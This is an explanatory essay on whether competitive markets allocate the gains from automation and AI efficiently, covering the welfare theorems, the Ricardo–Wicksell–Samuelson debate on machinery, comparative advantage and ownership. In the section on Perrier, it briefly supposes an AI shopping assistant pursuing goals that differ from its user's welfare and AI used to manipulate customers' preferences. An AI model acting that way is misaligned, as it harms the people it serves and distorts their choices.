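# Do markets allocate the gains from automation efficiently?

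## What "efficient" means, and how automation enters a market economy

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. It lets an economy produce more with the same labour, and the gain can reach buyers as lower prices, workers as higher wages, or the owners of machines and firms as profit. Economists have a general argument that voluntary trade at competitive prices puts labour, machines and materials to their best use. *Welfare Economics* (1987), an entry in the *New Palgrave* dictionary of economics, traces the idea to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The argument doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine does the work, so it ought to cover automation, including automation by artificial intelligence (AI). Economists who doubt that it does mostly accept the logic but dispute whether real markets meet its conditions. The answer also depends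 a lot on the meaning of "efficient", which is narrower in economics than in ordinary speech.

### How a task passes from a worker to a machine

Most economic models of automation treat production as a set of tasks. A translation agency has to find clients, translate texts, check the results and send invoices, and a machine may take over one of these tasks and leave the rest. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, the tasks in each sector lie along a line from 0 to 1. Either a machine or a worker can do the tasks below a threshold set by the current state of technology, and only a worker can do those above it. Automation advances when the threshold moves up.

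The threshold settles only what machines are able to do. Cost settles what they actually do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, give the rule for an economy with many groups of workers and a separate machine for each task. With one kind of worker and one machine it reduces to this:

price of a task = the smaller of (wage ÷ worker's output per hour) and (machine's hourly cost ÷ machine's output per hour)

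The firm gives the task to the worker or the machine, whichever costs less. Under competition, that lower cost is also the price of the task, since a firm that charged more would lose its customers to a rival using the cheaper method.

A machine can therefore be better than a person at a task and still not be used for it. Suppose a translator handles 10 pages an hour for an hourly wage of 20, and a machine handles 40 pages an hour but costs 100 an hour to run. The translator costs 2 a page and the machine 2.50, so the translator keeps the work. Machine time might cost that much because other users will pay for it. According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can remain employed even where AI is more productive at every task, because employment depends on the price of people relative to machines, though this leaves open what wage they would earn. Studies of "exposure" estimate which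 tasks AI could perform. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that such estimates do not by themselves establish that a firm will adopt the technology or that anyone will lose a job.

When a machine takes over a task, the payment for it goes to the machine's owners and makers instead of the worker. By itself, this lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The share can rise again when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and when buyers spend some of what they save on things that still need human work. Farming, the usual example, occupied 80% to 90% of the American workforce in the 18th century and occupies less than 2% now, yet labour still receives about two-thirds of national income, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). This one historical case does not guarantee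 that AI will follow the same path.

The labour share is also easy to confuse with pay, which can rise even as the share falls. If income per worker is 90 and labour receives two-thirds of it, the average worker gets 60. If automation raises income per worker to 150 while the labour share falls to half, the average worker gets 75. We can't tell from either figure whether the economy could have produced more than 150 per worker.

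### Prices that nobody sets

The efficiency argument concerns a competitive equilibrium, where prices equate supply and demand in every market and nobody is large enough to influence a price. At those prices, each person buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, and each firm makes the largest profit it can. Labour is one of the markets, so everyone who wants a job at the equilibrium wage has one.

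*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) sets out such an equilibrium for an economy that produces AI. It has a price for AI, a price for final goods and three wages: one for workers whom AI can replace, such as translators; one for workers who help to build AI, such as engineers; and one for workers whom AI helps but does not replace, such as doctors and teachers. Below a certain level of productivity, AI goes unused because the workers it would replace are cheaper. Above that level, no firm will pay a replaceable worker more than it would pay for AI to do the same work, so these workers' wages fall with the price of AI, while total output rises.

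### A translator and a machine

Suppose a translator earns 100 a day, and a new machine does the same day's work for 30. The 30 covers everything the machine uses up, such as electricity, computing equipment and upkeep, plus an ordinary return for whoever financed it. Buyers want the same amount of translation as before.

An agency that switches to the machine saves 70. Rival agencies can get the same machine, so competition pushes the price of a day's translation down from 100 to 30, and buyers gain the 70. The translator's next-best job pays 60, so taking it means losing 40 a day. Society as a whole gains the difference, 30.

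Counting goods instead of money gives the same answer. Buyers get their translations either way. The translator now produces something else worth 60 a day, and the machine uses up resources worth 30, so the net gain is 30.

Now suppose the translator finds no other work. Buyers still gain 70, but the translator loses 100, so society loses 30 a day (leaving aside whatever the free time is worth). The economy produces no more than before, and each day it spends 30 on electricity and equipment to do what the idle translator could have done.

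The agency's sums are the same in both cases. It compares 100 with 30 and switches. A little algebra shows what is missing from its comparison. Let *w* be the translator's wage, *m* the cost of the machine, and *b* the value of what the translator does next. Then:

- the saving, which competition passes on to buyers, is *w* − *m*
- the translator's loss is *w* − *b*
- society's gain is (*w* − *m*) − (*w* − *b*) = *b* − *m*

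The wage cancels out in the last line, so society's gain depends on the value of the translator's next activity, which the agency's accounts don't record. Whenever *m* is between *b* and *w*, the agency will switch and society will lose as a result. Acemoglu and Restrepo derive a condition of the same form for a whole economy, where the gap between *w* and *b* comes from rents, meaning pay above the minimum needed to keep a worker in the job.

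John Hicks, one of the founders of modern welfare economics, saw the practical difficulty long before AI. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), he discussed the closure of surplus firms and warned economists to be very sure that the labour and capital set free would move to more productive uses, which he said is not always certain.

### Efficiency and compensation

The sums above weigh one person's gain against another's loss as if money mattered equally to both. Many economists distrust that assumption, and the standard definition of efficiency avoids it. A state of the economy is Pareto efficient, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Hicks stressed that an economy has indefinitely many such states, with different distributions of wealth. If two people divide 100 between them without waste, splits of 50 and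 50 or 99 and 1 are both Pareto efficient.

Pareto efficiency is still a demanding standard. According to *Welfare Economics*, if people made their production and consumption decisions by throwing darts, the chance of hitting a Pareto-efficient state would be zero. The claim that markets reach such a state is therefore substantial.

An economy can move to a Pareto-efficient state without making a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Once the machine exists and a job worth 60 is open, it is inefficient for the translator to keep translating, because a different arrangement could leave both the translator and the buyers better off. But the market ends this inefficiency in a way that leaves the translator 40 worse off.

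Hicks recognised that this problem is general, because any change in prices helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. Hardly any economic change is therefore a Pareto improvement. In 1939 he and Nicholas Kaldor proposed a weaker standard, the potential compensation (Kaldor-Hicks) test. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do so. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He wrote that whether the landowners should receive anything was a political question on which an economist, as such, could hardly pronounce (quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*).

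If the translator finds a job at 60, she needs 40 in compensation. Buyers could pay that out of their gain of 70 and keep 30, so the change passes the compensation test. If she finds no work, she needs 100, which is more than the buyers gain, so the change fails.

The test has two well-known weaknesses. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change increases the quantity of one good and reduces that of another, the change and its reversal can both pass the test. He proposed accepting a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. This problem doesn't arise in the translator example because buyers consume the same amount of translation throughout, so the gains and losses are all sums of money. The other weakness is that the compensation is hypothetical. Hicks defended the test but observed that reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated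 a roll of victims".

### Losses through prices and losses through smoke

Economists distinguish the harm the agency does to the translator from the harm a polluter does to its neighbours, and they do not automatically count the first as waste. Pollution is an externality, an effect on other people that the person causing it does not pay for. *Welfare Economics* gives the example of a factory whose smoke damages another factory downwind. The owner of the first factory ignores the damage and produces too much, so the two factories together yield less than they could.

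A pecuniary externality works only through prices. Suppose the translator in the example has no other job to go to and agrees to keep translating for 30 a day, matching the machine. Buyers gain 70 a day and the translator loses 70. The same person does the same work and nobody has to build or run a machine, so total output is unchanged and income has only moved from the translator to the buyers.

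This version also explains the loss of 30 when the translator found no work. The translator's pay did not fall to match the machine's cost, so the job went to the machine and the translator sat idle. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) gives two reasons why pay may not fall that far. Employers may pay more than the market requires to get better effort, and a wage low enough to compete with machines may be too low to live on.

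Korinek and Stiglitz also classify the fall in wages from worker-replacing machines as a pecuniary externality. They add that such price effects are harmless to efficiency only if people could have insured themselves against them beforehand.

### Three questions, one of which is about efficiency

For any piece of automation, we can ask whether the total gain is as large as it could be, who receives it, and whether everyone is better off. The table shows the versions of the example, plus one in which buyers pay the translator 50 a day out of their savings.

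| What happens to the translator | Buyers | Translator | Total | Is the total as large as it could be? | Does everyone gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the job at 60 | +70 | −40 | +30 | Yes | No |
| Takes the job at 60 and receives 50 from buyers | +20 | +10 | +30 | Yes | Yes |
| Finds no work | +70 | −100 | −30 | No | No |
| Has no other job and keeps translating for 30 | +70 | −70 | 0 | Yes | No |

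"Efficient" describes only the total, not how it is divided. The outcome can be efficient whether the translator loses 40, gains 10 or loses 70. Markets can therefore handle automation efficiently without workers sharing in the gains, and workers' losses alone don't show that anything was wasted. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the wages of replaceable workers fall while total output rises by enough to compensate them, but whether they are compensated depends on taxes and transfers. Korinek and Stiglitz think economists set themselves too easy a goal when they say only that technological progress *can* make everybody better off, without explaining how.

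The argument that markets make the total as large as it could be needs the following conditions:

- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence a price.
- Prices and wages move until supply equals demand in every market, including the market for labour.
- Nobody's activity harms or helps others outside the price system, as smoke does.
- Markets are complete: people can trade every good for every date and every contingency, and so can insure against every risk.
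- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- Firms choose among technologies that already exist. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the argument does not extend to the choice of what to invent.

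## The argument that competitive prices handle machines like any other supply

The formal version of the efficiency argument is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in the 1950s. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) states that if markets are complete and people always want more of something, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) The theorem also assumes that everyone takes prices as given and that nobody's actions affect other people outside the price system.

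### The premises

A firm that owned the only translation machine would not take prices as given. It could profitably raise the price of translation by refusing work that buyers value above its cost. If markets were complete, a translator could buy a contract today that pays out if a machine takes over her work in ten years. The premise about side effects rules out harm such as the factory smoke described earlier.

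The proof fails without the premise that people always want more of something. Suppose a landlord has everything he wants and lets ten loaves go stale. Giving them to a hungry neighbour would help the neighbour and leave the landlord no worse off, so the outcome isn't Pareto efficient. Yet no trade will correct it, because the neighbour has nothing to offer that the landlord wants. Economists call the premise local nonsatiation. It means that close to any basket of goods there is always another that the person would prefer.

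### The proof

Suppose an economy is in competitive equilibrium, and somebody proposes rearranging jobs, production and consumption in a way that would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The proof adds up the cost of the proposal at existing market prices.

1. Take a person who would be better off. Her new basket must cost more than her present one. If it didn't, she could have afforded it already and would have bought it.
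2. Take anyone else. He would be at least as well off as now, so his new basket must cost at least as much as his present one. If it cost less, he could have bought it and had money left over. Since he always wants more of something, he could have spent that money on a basket better than the one he chose.
3. Add up all the baskets. The proposed ones cost more in total than the present ones.
4. The economy cannot produce baskets worth more in total. Each firm already makes the largest profit it can at these prices, so no other use of the same labour, land and materials would yield output of greater value.

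Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no such rearrangement exists. In symbols, let *p* be the list of prices, *xᵢ* the present basket of person *i*, and *xᵢ′* the proposed one. Then:

- step 3: Σ *p·xᵢ′* > Σ *p·xᵢ*
- step 4: Σ *p·xᵢ′* ≤ Σ *p·xᵢ*

In the earlier example, a machine does a day's translation for 30 after automation, and the translator does other work worth 60. Suppose an official proposes to switch off the machine and send her back to translating. This would free resources worth 30 but give up output worth 60, so everyone's baskets together would be worth 30 less. At least one person's basket would therefore cost less than before, and by step 2 that person would be worse off.

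### Where machines enter

Machines matter only to step 4. Economists represent all the production plans an economy could carry out as a set, and a new machine adds plans to it. Step 4 requires firms to choose the most valuable plan in the set, whatever the set contains. Steps 1 and 2 are about people choosing among baskets of goods, and both steps hold whether a person or a machine produced the goods. The proof is therefore the same for a power loom, a translation program or a robot.

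However, the first welfare theorem applies to each technology separately. An economy can be Pareto efficient with or without the machine. The theorem does not rank the two economies, so it does not show that people prefer the one with the machine.

The proof also assumes that a competitive equilibrium exists, which is less certain for software. Suppose an AI model costs a billion dollars to develop and almost nothing to copy. Competition would push its price down to the cost of copying, so the developer would never recover the billion. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell described the general problem in the early 20th century. If a larger firm can always produce more cheaply than a smaller one, the largest drives out the rest, and no competitive equilibrium exists.

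### Ricardo changes his mind

The dispute over whether markets make good use of machinery is more than a century older than the theorem. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, was at first optimistic, and told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) compare this statement with the experience of Britain's handloom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

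Ricardo at first reasoned, much as many economists would today, that a machine that makes stockings more cheaply benefits everyone who buys them. If it puts some stocking makers out of work, the capital that employed them still exists, and its owners will use it to produce something else. People will buy that too, because their desire for goods has no clear limit.

Ricardo retracted this view as it applied to workers in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had assumed that a country's gross produce, which is everything it makes, rises whenever its net produce does. Net produce is what remains for landlords and capitalists after workers have had their share.

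In his example, a capitalist owns £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 pays wages for the year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for next year's wages. If the machine and the remaining workers then produce necessities worth £7,500 a year, he can replace the £5,500 and take £2,000 again. His income hasn't changed, but the output of necessities has halved and most of his workers have lost their jobs.

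Ricardo concluded that workers who believed machinery often harmed them were not simply prejudiced. He added a case in which output rises but workers still lose. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that he can get a bigger harvest by using the food that supports 50 of them to keep horses instead. When he makes the switch, the 50 men are left unemployed unless the larger harvest allows someone to hire them for other work.

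Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery. He argued that inventions usually arrive gradually, so they mostly absorb new savings and seldom pull existing capital away from wages. Cheaper goods also make it easier to save, and the savings eventually pay for new jobs. If a country rejected machines, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

### Wicksell's reply

Wicksell thought Ricardo had ended his analysis one step too early. Dismissed workers look for other jobs, and their competition lowers wages. Lower wages then make it profitable again to use methods that need many workers. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, describes the result as the opposite of Ricardo's, with technical progress raising gross product and preserving jobs.

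Wicksell's example has ten equal estates with 100 labourers each. Every estate produces goods worth 100,000 shillings a year, pays each labourer 500, and leaves its owner 50,000. One owner then adopts a new method that needs only 50 labourers and produces goods worth 77,500. His output falls by 22,500 but his wage bill falls by 25,000, so his profit rises to 52,500. If nothing else happened, total output would be lower, as Ricardo feared.

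But the 50 dismissed labourers want work, so the wage drops to 450. At that wage, each of the nine other estates hires five of them, and the owner who dismissed them rehires the last five. Each group of five adds output worth 2,400. Total output ends at 1,001,500, slightly more than at the start, and everyone has a job. Each estate now earns its owner 55,150 under either method, so no other owner gains by switching.

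He also proved the general case. Suppose *m* acres use the old method with *x* labourers per acre, and *n* acres use the new one with *y* labourers per acre. Output per acre is *f*(*x*) under the old method and *φ*(*y*) under the new. With fixed amounts of land and labour, total output *m f*(*x*) + *n φ*(*y*) is largest when two conditions hold:

- *f′*(*x*) = *φ′*(*y*)
- *f*(*x*) − *x f′*(*x*) = *φ*(*y*) − *y φ′*(*y*)

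Here *f′*(*x*) is the output that one more labourer would add. Under the first condition, an extra labourer adds the same amount with either method. Under the second, an acre earns the same rent with either method. Competition brings about both conditions, because labourers move to higher wages and landowners switch to whichever method pays them more. The market therefore reaches the largest output that the land and labour allow.

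Labourers still lose in the example, as their total pay falls from 500,000 to 450,000 while the landowners' income rises from 500,000 to 551,500. The landowners could repay the whole loss and keep 1,500, so the change narrowly passes the potential compensation test. Wicksell thought it a serious error to believe that free competition is enough to satisfy everyone's needs as far as possible. If the market wage was too low to live on, he preferred to let it fall and have the landowners top it up, because forcing employers to pay a living wage would leave many labourers idle. According to Humphrey, innovation in Wicksell's account benefits everyone if profit-sharing accompanies it.

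### Samuelson's verdict

The American economist Paul Samuelson argued in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) that Wicksell had himself made a mistake, and he published a sequel, *Ricardo Was Right!*, in 1989. Wicksell had assumed a fixed number of workers, while Ricardo, like other economists of his time, believed that population grows when wages are above subsistence and shrinks when they are below it. Samuelson showed that, on Ricardo's assumption, a profitable invention can reduce total output even though wages adjust freely and everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one.

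Wicksell's figures illustrate this. Suppose a labourer needs 500 to live. At a wage of 450, the population shrinks until labour is scarce enough for the wage to return to 500. At that wage, the new method earns an owner 52,500 and the old one 50,000, so all ten estates switch to the new method and together employ 500 labourers.

| | Before the invention | Population stays the same (Wicksell) | Population adjusts until the wage is 500 (Ricardo's assumption) |
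|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wage | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Total wages | 500,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 |
| Landowners' income | 500,000 | 551,500 | 525,000 |
| Total output | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500 | 775,000 |

In the last column, net produce is higher and gross produce is lower, as Ricardo described. This outcome doesn't violate the first welfare theorem. In *La Falacia Clásica Clásica*, the Spanish version of "The Classical Classical Fallacy", Samuelson (1994) explains that the economy can be Pareto efficient in every period while wages and population decline. The estates get as much as they can out of the labourers who remain. Wicksell mistakenly thought that efficiency rules out a fall in total output.

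Samuelson rejected other parts of Ricardo's chapter. Ricardo had blamed capitalists who turn wage funds into machines, but Samuelson showed that the harm does not depend on this. In his simplest example, which has no machines, landowners grow corn with land and labour in fixed proportions, and someone discovers how to grow it with fewer workers. The wage drops, population falls, and the same amount of corn goes to fewer labourers and richer landowners. An invention that replaced machinery with raw materials could do the same kind of harm. Samuelson also suspected that Ricardo's closing reassurances were wishful thinking. But he noted that real wages have risen with technical change since 1750, so the possibility of harm does not prove that a typical invention causes it.

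Wicksell's assumption of a fixed population is more realistic for a modern economy, at least over a few decades. But a milder form of Ricardo's result still applies. If 500 of the labourers would rather stay at home than work for a wage below 500, total output falls as far as in the last column. Nobody starves, and the outcome is efficient because these labourers value their time at home more than any employer would pay for it.

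### Prices and scattered knowledge

Wicksell assumed that landowners know what every method would earn them and that labourers know where the jobs are. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, thought that economists who assumed such knowledge had skipped the hardest part of the problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if a single mind knew all the relevant facts, but each person knows only a few of them. A shipper knows which ships are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such knowledge rarely gets into statistics, so a central planner cannot collect it.

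Hayek used tin as an example. If a new use for tin appears or a mine closes, the price rises. People who use tin economise, people who make substitutes produce more, and the users of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system that lets each producer watch just a few dials.

An agency choosing between a translator and a machine would ideally know what else the translator, and the machine's chips and electricity, could be used for. It can't find this out. But if machine time costs 100 an hour because hospitals and engineers are bidding for it, the agency will leave the machine to them without needing to know about them. The translator's wage is an equally good guide only if it matches the value of what she could produce elsewhere.

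This argument differs from the theorem, and Hayek claimed less for it. He thought that people respond to prices by moving in the right direction, but that the result is probably never perfect in the economist's sense. He also wrote that prices work less well as they become more rigid, and he regarded equilibrium analysis as only a preliminary to studying how economies behave. A reader can accept everything in his essay and still doubt that automation ends in a Pareto-efficient state, because he was comparing markets with central planning, not with an ideal.

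### Comparative advantage

Relative prices also explain how people can keep working alongside machines that are better at everything. People can still have a comparative advantage in a task, meaning that they give up less other work to do it than a machine would. The economist Brian Albrecht used this idea in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) to argue against a widely read essay that imagined AI causing mass unemployment and an economic crisis by 2028.

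Albrecht supposes that AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at in-person care. If a person can produce one unit of either in an hour, an AI system can produce 100 units of code or 10 units of care. The AI system therefore gives up 10 units of code for each unit of care it produces, while a person gives up only one, so less code is lost when people provide the care.

Suppose one person moves from coding to care for an hour. The economy loses one unit of code and gains one unit of care. An AI system can then provide one less unit of care and write 10 more units of code. The economy ends up with the same amount of care and 9 more units of code.

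Albrecht argues that people must, mathematically, have a comparative advantage in something. The only exception is an AI that is better than people by exactly the same factor at every task, in which case it doesn't matter which tasks people do. He accepts that wages may fall, and sees the fall as the adjustment that keeps people competitive. Wicksell's labourers also found work because their wages fell.

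The calculation depends on AI time being scarce. Care is left to people because an hour an AI system spends on care is an hour it can't spend coding. Suppose an hour of AI time costs 100. If AI systems do some of both tasks, code sells for 1 a unit and care for 10, and a human carer earns 10 an hour. If AI then becomes so plentiful that an hour costs 5, the price of code falls to 0.05, the price of care to 0.50, and the carer's hourly pay to 0.50. People still have a comparative advantage in care, and an hour's pay still buys as much code as before, but it buys only a twentieth as much of anything whose price has not fallen, such as food or land.

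### A product and a workforce

How plentiful AI becomes is therefore central, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks ordinary economic intuition is a poor guide to this for AI that can do all human work. Economists have one well-founded rule about workers and another about goods, and both rules apply to such AI.

As a rule, a larger population doesn't make labour worthless. Newcomers buy things, start firms and find new work to do, and crowded cities are often the most productive places. Nor does rising demand for a product usually keep it expensive, because manufacturers expand and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price stays close to its cost. The rule for workers implies that AI labour should stay valuable however much of it there is, but the rule for goods implies that it should become cheap.

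If an hour of AI labour produces something worth 30 and costs 1 to supply, anyone who runs another copy makes 29 an hour, so owners keep adding copies. This may lower the value of an hour towards 1, and the wages of people who do the same work will fall with it. Or the cost may rise towards 30 as chips, energy and land become scarce. If neither happens quickly, because new uses keep appearing and production keeps getting cheaper, the AI workforce grows at an unprecedented speed. Byrnes believes that many economists overlook this last possibility because they think of AI as capital and reason about it only in that way.

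His objection does not refute the theorem. The proof does not distinguish between a cheap product and a growing workforce, and competitive prices could equate supply and demand in any of these cases. But it is a good objection to a looser claim that people often attach to the theorem, that because earlier machines were just another supply and workers did well, the same will happen with AI. The proof supports treating AI as another supply, but it has no bearing on whether workers will do well.

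Some of Byrnes's critics answer that AI systems differ from new workers because they don't consume anything for its own sake. Byrnes replies that an AI system could put its resources into a project such as curing cancer, much as some rich people spend their money on rockets. He regards the distinction between a machine's running costs and a person's consumption as mere accounting. A slaveowner's books would count the slaves' food as an input, like fuel for a tractor. If the law freed them, the same food would count as consumption.

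He may well be right when it comes to predicting how fast an economy grows, but the line is essential for judging whether the economy is efficient, because Pareto efficiency depends on whose gains and losses count. A slave economy, for example, could look efficient only to someone who did not count the slaves.

### Choosers and tools

Perrier argues that the theorem has always depended on this line. The usual version separates people, who make choices and whose welfare counts, from tools, which do not choose and have no welfare. AI may not fit this division. An AI system could be a tool, a delegate that chooses on someone's behalf, an independent economic actor whose welfare counts, or a being whose welfare counts because it is conscious. Perrier doesn't claim that any present system is conscious, and points out that a system can be powerful in markets without having any welfare. But an allocation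 that is efficient when only humans count might not be efficient when some AI systems count too.

Delegates are the more immediate difficulty. Step 1 of the proof relies on each person having bought the best basket she could afford. If an AI assistant does her shopping and its goal differs from her welfare, she may end up with a worse one. Perrier derives a limit on how much she can lose. Let *W* be the value of a basket to her, *U* the score that the assistant gives it, and *D* = *U* − *W* the assistant's error. She would do best with basket *a*, but the assistant buys basket *b* because it has the highest score. Since *U*(*b*) is at least as large as *U*(*a*), it follows that:

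*W*(*a*) − *W*(*b*) ≤ *D*(*b*) − *D*(*a*) ≤ 2 × the largest error

If the assistant never misjudges a basket by more than 5, she loses at most 10. The worst case is that it underrates her best basket by 5 and overrates another by 5.

Perrier gives two more examples. In one, a company sells an AI service and also uses AI to shape what its customers want. The customers can become worse off even if the service is cheap and the market clears. In the other, AI produces false certificates so convincing that buyers cannot tell real goods from fake ones, and both sell at the same price.

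Economists already know these problems as externalities, hidden information and conflicts between principals and agents. Perrier agrees but argues that AI makes them more common and larger. This is plausible, but a theorem and three stylised examples cannot establish it. One could also reply that the theorem covers people who value making their own choices, because this is just another preference. Perrier has a stronger answer to this objection, which is that preferences manipulated by an AI system are a poor measure of people's welfare.

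The paper then proves a version of the theorem that allows for all these roles, provided that someone prices, assigns or regulates every effect they have. The conditions are demanding. For example, an assistant with the wrong goal must, after correction, buy what its user would have chosen for herself, which comes close to assuming the problem is solved. The result is more useful as a checklist of what can go wrong than as reassurance. Perrier concludes that AGI does not invalidate the first welfare theorem, and that the original proof still applies wherever AI systems are tools and the other premises hold.

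### Speed, shares and survival

Even when all its premises hold, the theorem describes an economy whose prices have already settled. It does not show how long that takes or what people lose in the meantime. Wicksell's 50 labourers have no income between dismissal and rehiring, and his totals leave this out. The handloom weavers' pay fell over about 14 years, a large part of a working life.

The theorem doesn't restrict who receives the gains either. The proof starts from whatever people own, and it works even if one family owns every machine. A companion result, the second welfare theorem, shows that under further conditions a government could reach any efficient division by making lump-sum transfers and leaving the rest to markets, but neither theorem gives any reason to expect that a government will do so.

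The proof also doesn't require that everyone end up with enough food to live on. In Samuelson's corn economy, the wage can fall to zero right after the invention, and the labourers' survival then depends on what they own besides their labour. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because feeding the labourers would leave the landowners with less corn.

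## Who owns the machines, and why an efficient outcome can leave people poor

A competitive equilibrium takes ownership as given. People come to the market with whatever labour, land, machines and shares they already have, and prices determine how much these will buy.

Suppose two people live on an island. Ada owns machines that bake 1,000 loaves a year. Ben owns nothing and bakes 10 loaves a year by hand. If Ben had owned three-tenths of the machines, Ada would have 700 loaves and Ben 310. The island produces 1,010 loaves in both cases, and both outcomes are Pareto efficient, because neither person can have more bread unless the other has less.

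Ownership of American companies is closer to the first case. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give the figures in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. The wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of publicly traded shares in 2023, and the poorer half held 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel consider a bad way to share in the gains from automation, since a cheap house plays no part in producing chips, robots or energy.

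### The second welfare theorem

The second welfare theorem concerns changes in this starting point. Under further conditions, people can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome, such as 700 loaves for Ada and 310 for Ben, through ordinary trade, given the right prices and lump-sum transfers.

The main further condition is that there are no large economies of scale and that people like a mixture of goods at least as much as an extreme. The proof uses this condition to show that a flat surface separates everything the economy can produce from everything people would prefer to the chosen outcome. The slope of that surface gives the prices. Economies of scale, such as those in software, can make such a surface impossible.

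The transfers are a bigger difficulty. A lump-sum tax doesn't depend on anything the taxpayer chooses to do. Suppose Ada could build another machine that bakes 100 loaves a year and costs her the equivalent of 80. She builds it if she owes a fixed 300 loaves a year, because she keeps all 100 of the extra loaves. If she owes 30% of her output instead, she keeps only 70, so she doesn't build it and the island loses a worthwhile machine.

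A government would like to base each person's fixed tax bill on what they could earn, but it can observe only what they actually earn and own. If the bill depends on those, people can reduce it by earning or saving less. A poll tax avoids this problem but takes as much from Ben as from Ada. A surprise tax on existing machines is close to a lump sum because the machines are already built, but owners who expect another will invest less. Paying money out is easier than raising it, because an equal payment to everyone doesn't depend on anyone's choices.

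However, equal payments do not fully compensate the people who lose most. In an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel pointed out that a government can't tell exactly who lost a job to AI. Voters might also resent paying a former Meta employee $200,000 a year when many people who still work earn far less. Trammell thought this would be a serious problem only in a narrow range of cases. If AI can replace very large numbers of workers, total output will probably grow fast enough to pay for generous support. The exception is AI that costs only slightly less than the workers it replaces, because it displaces them without adding much output to share.

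### A ceiling on wages

Without transfers, most people depend on what their labour will fetch. Where a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, no employer will pay the worker more than the machine would cost for the same output. Let *m* be the cost of an hour of machine time, and let *hⱼ* and *aⱼ* be what the worker and the machine produce in an hour at task *j*. If machines can do every task, the hourly wage *w* obeys:

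*w* ≤ *m* × (the largest value of *hⱼ* ÷ *aⱼ*)

The fraction is largest for the task in which the worker has a comparative advantage, so comparative advantage determines which job the worker should do. But the worker's pay also depends on *m*, which can fall without limit.

The translator in the earlier example translates 10 pages an hour to the machine's 40. If she proofreads 12 pages an hour and the machine 60, she is a quarter as fast as the machine at translation and a fifth as fast at proofreading, so she should translate. When machine time costs 100 an hour, she can earn up to 25 an hour. When it costs 8, she still has a comparative advantage in translation, but she can earn at most 2 an hour, or 16 for an eight-hour day.

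Whether she can live on 16 depends on how other prices have changed. Suppose she used to need 30 a day, 20 for food and other goods and 10 for rent. If automation reduces the cost of the goods from 20 to 2, she needs only 12 and is better off than the fall in her wage suggests. AI Frontiers makes the same point about a shoemaker who competes with machines and earns less per hour, but can buy more with each hour's work because machines have made other goods cheap too. But if richer people or data centres compete for the land and push her rent to 20, she needs 22 and can't earn it.

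### Equilibrium without survival

Textbook proofs that an equilibrium exists often assume that everyone could survive without trading at all. Jeffrey Coles and Peter Hammond removed this assumption in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (1995). Removing it creates a mathematical problem, because a small rise in the price of food can push a person below the minimum needed to survive, and that person's demand then jumps. In a very large population with varied wealth, only a few people are close to that minimum at any given price, so total demand still changes smoothly. They showed that an equilibrium can then exist, and be Pareto efficient, even though some people do not survive.

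In the island example, Ben starves if he needs 20 loaves to live and can bake only 10. Ada could save him by giving him 10 loaves, or 1% of what she has. The outcome in which he starves is still Pareto efficient, because saving him would leave Ada with slightly less.

The economist Amartya Sen described real famines in similar terms in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). Sen defined a person's entitlement as everything they can legally obtain by producing it, buying it with what they own or earn, or receiving it from the state. People starve when their entitlement no longer includes enough food, which can happen without any large fall in the food supply.

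Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, in which he estimated that about three million people died. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had driven up the price of rice much faster than rural wages, and farm labourers, fishermen and barbers could no longer earn enough to buy the rice they needed. Some historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, believe the shortage was worse than Sen thought. Hoarding and barriers to trade between provinces also meant that Bengal was far from a competitive equilibrium. But Sen's argument about entitlement does not depend on these failures. Anything that lowers the price of labour relative to food, including a machine, can have the same effect.

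### Measuring the labour share

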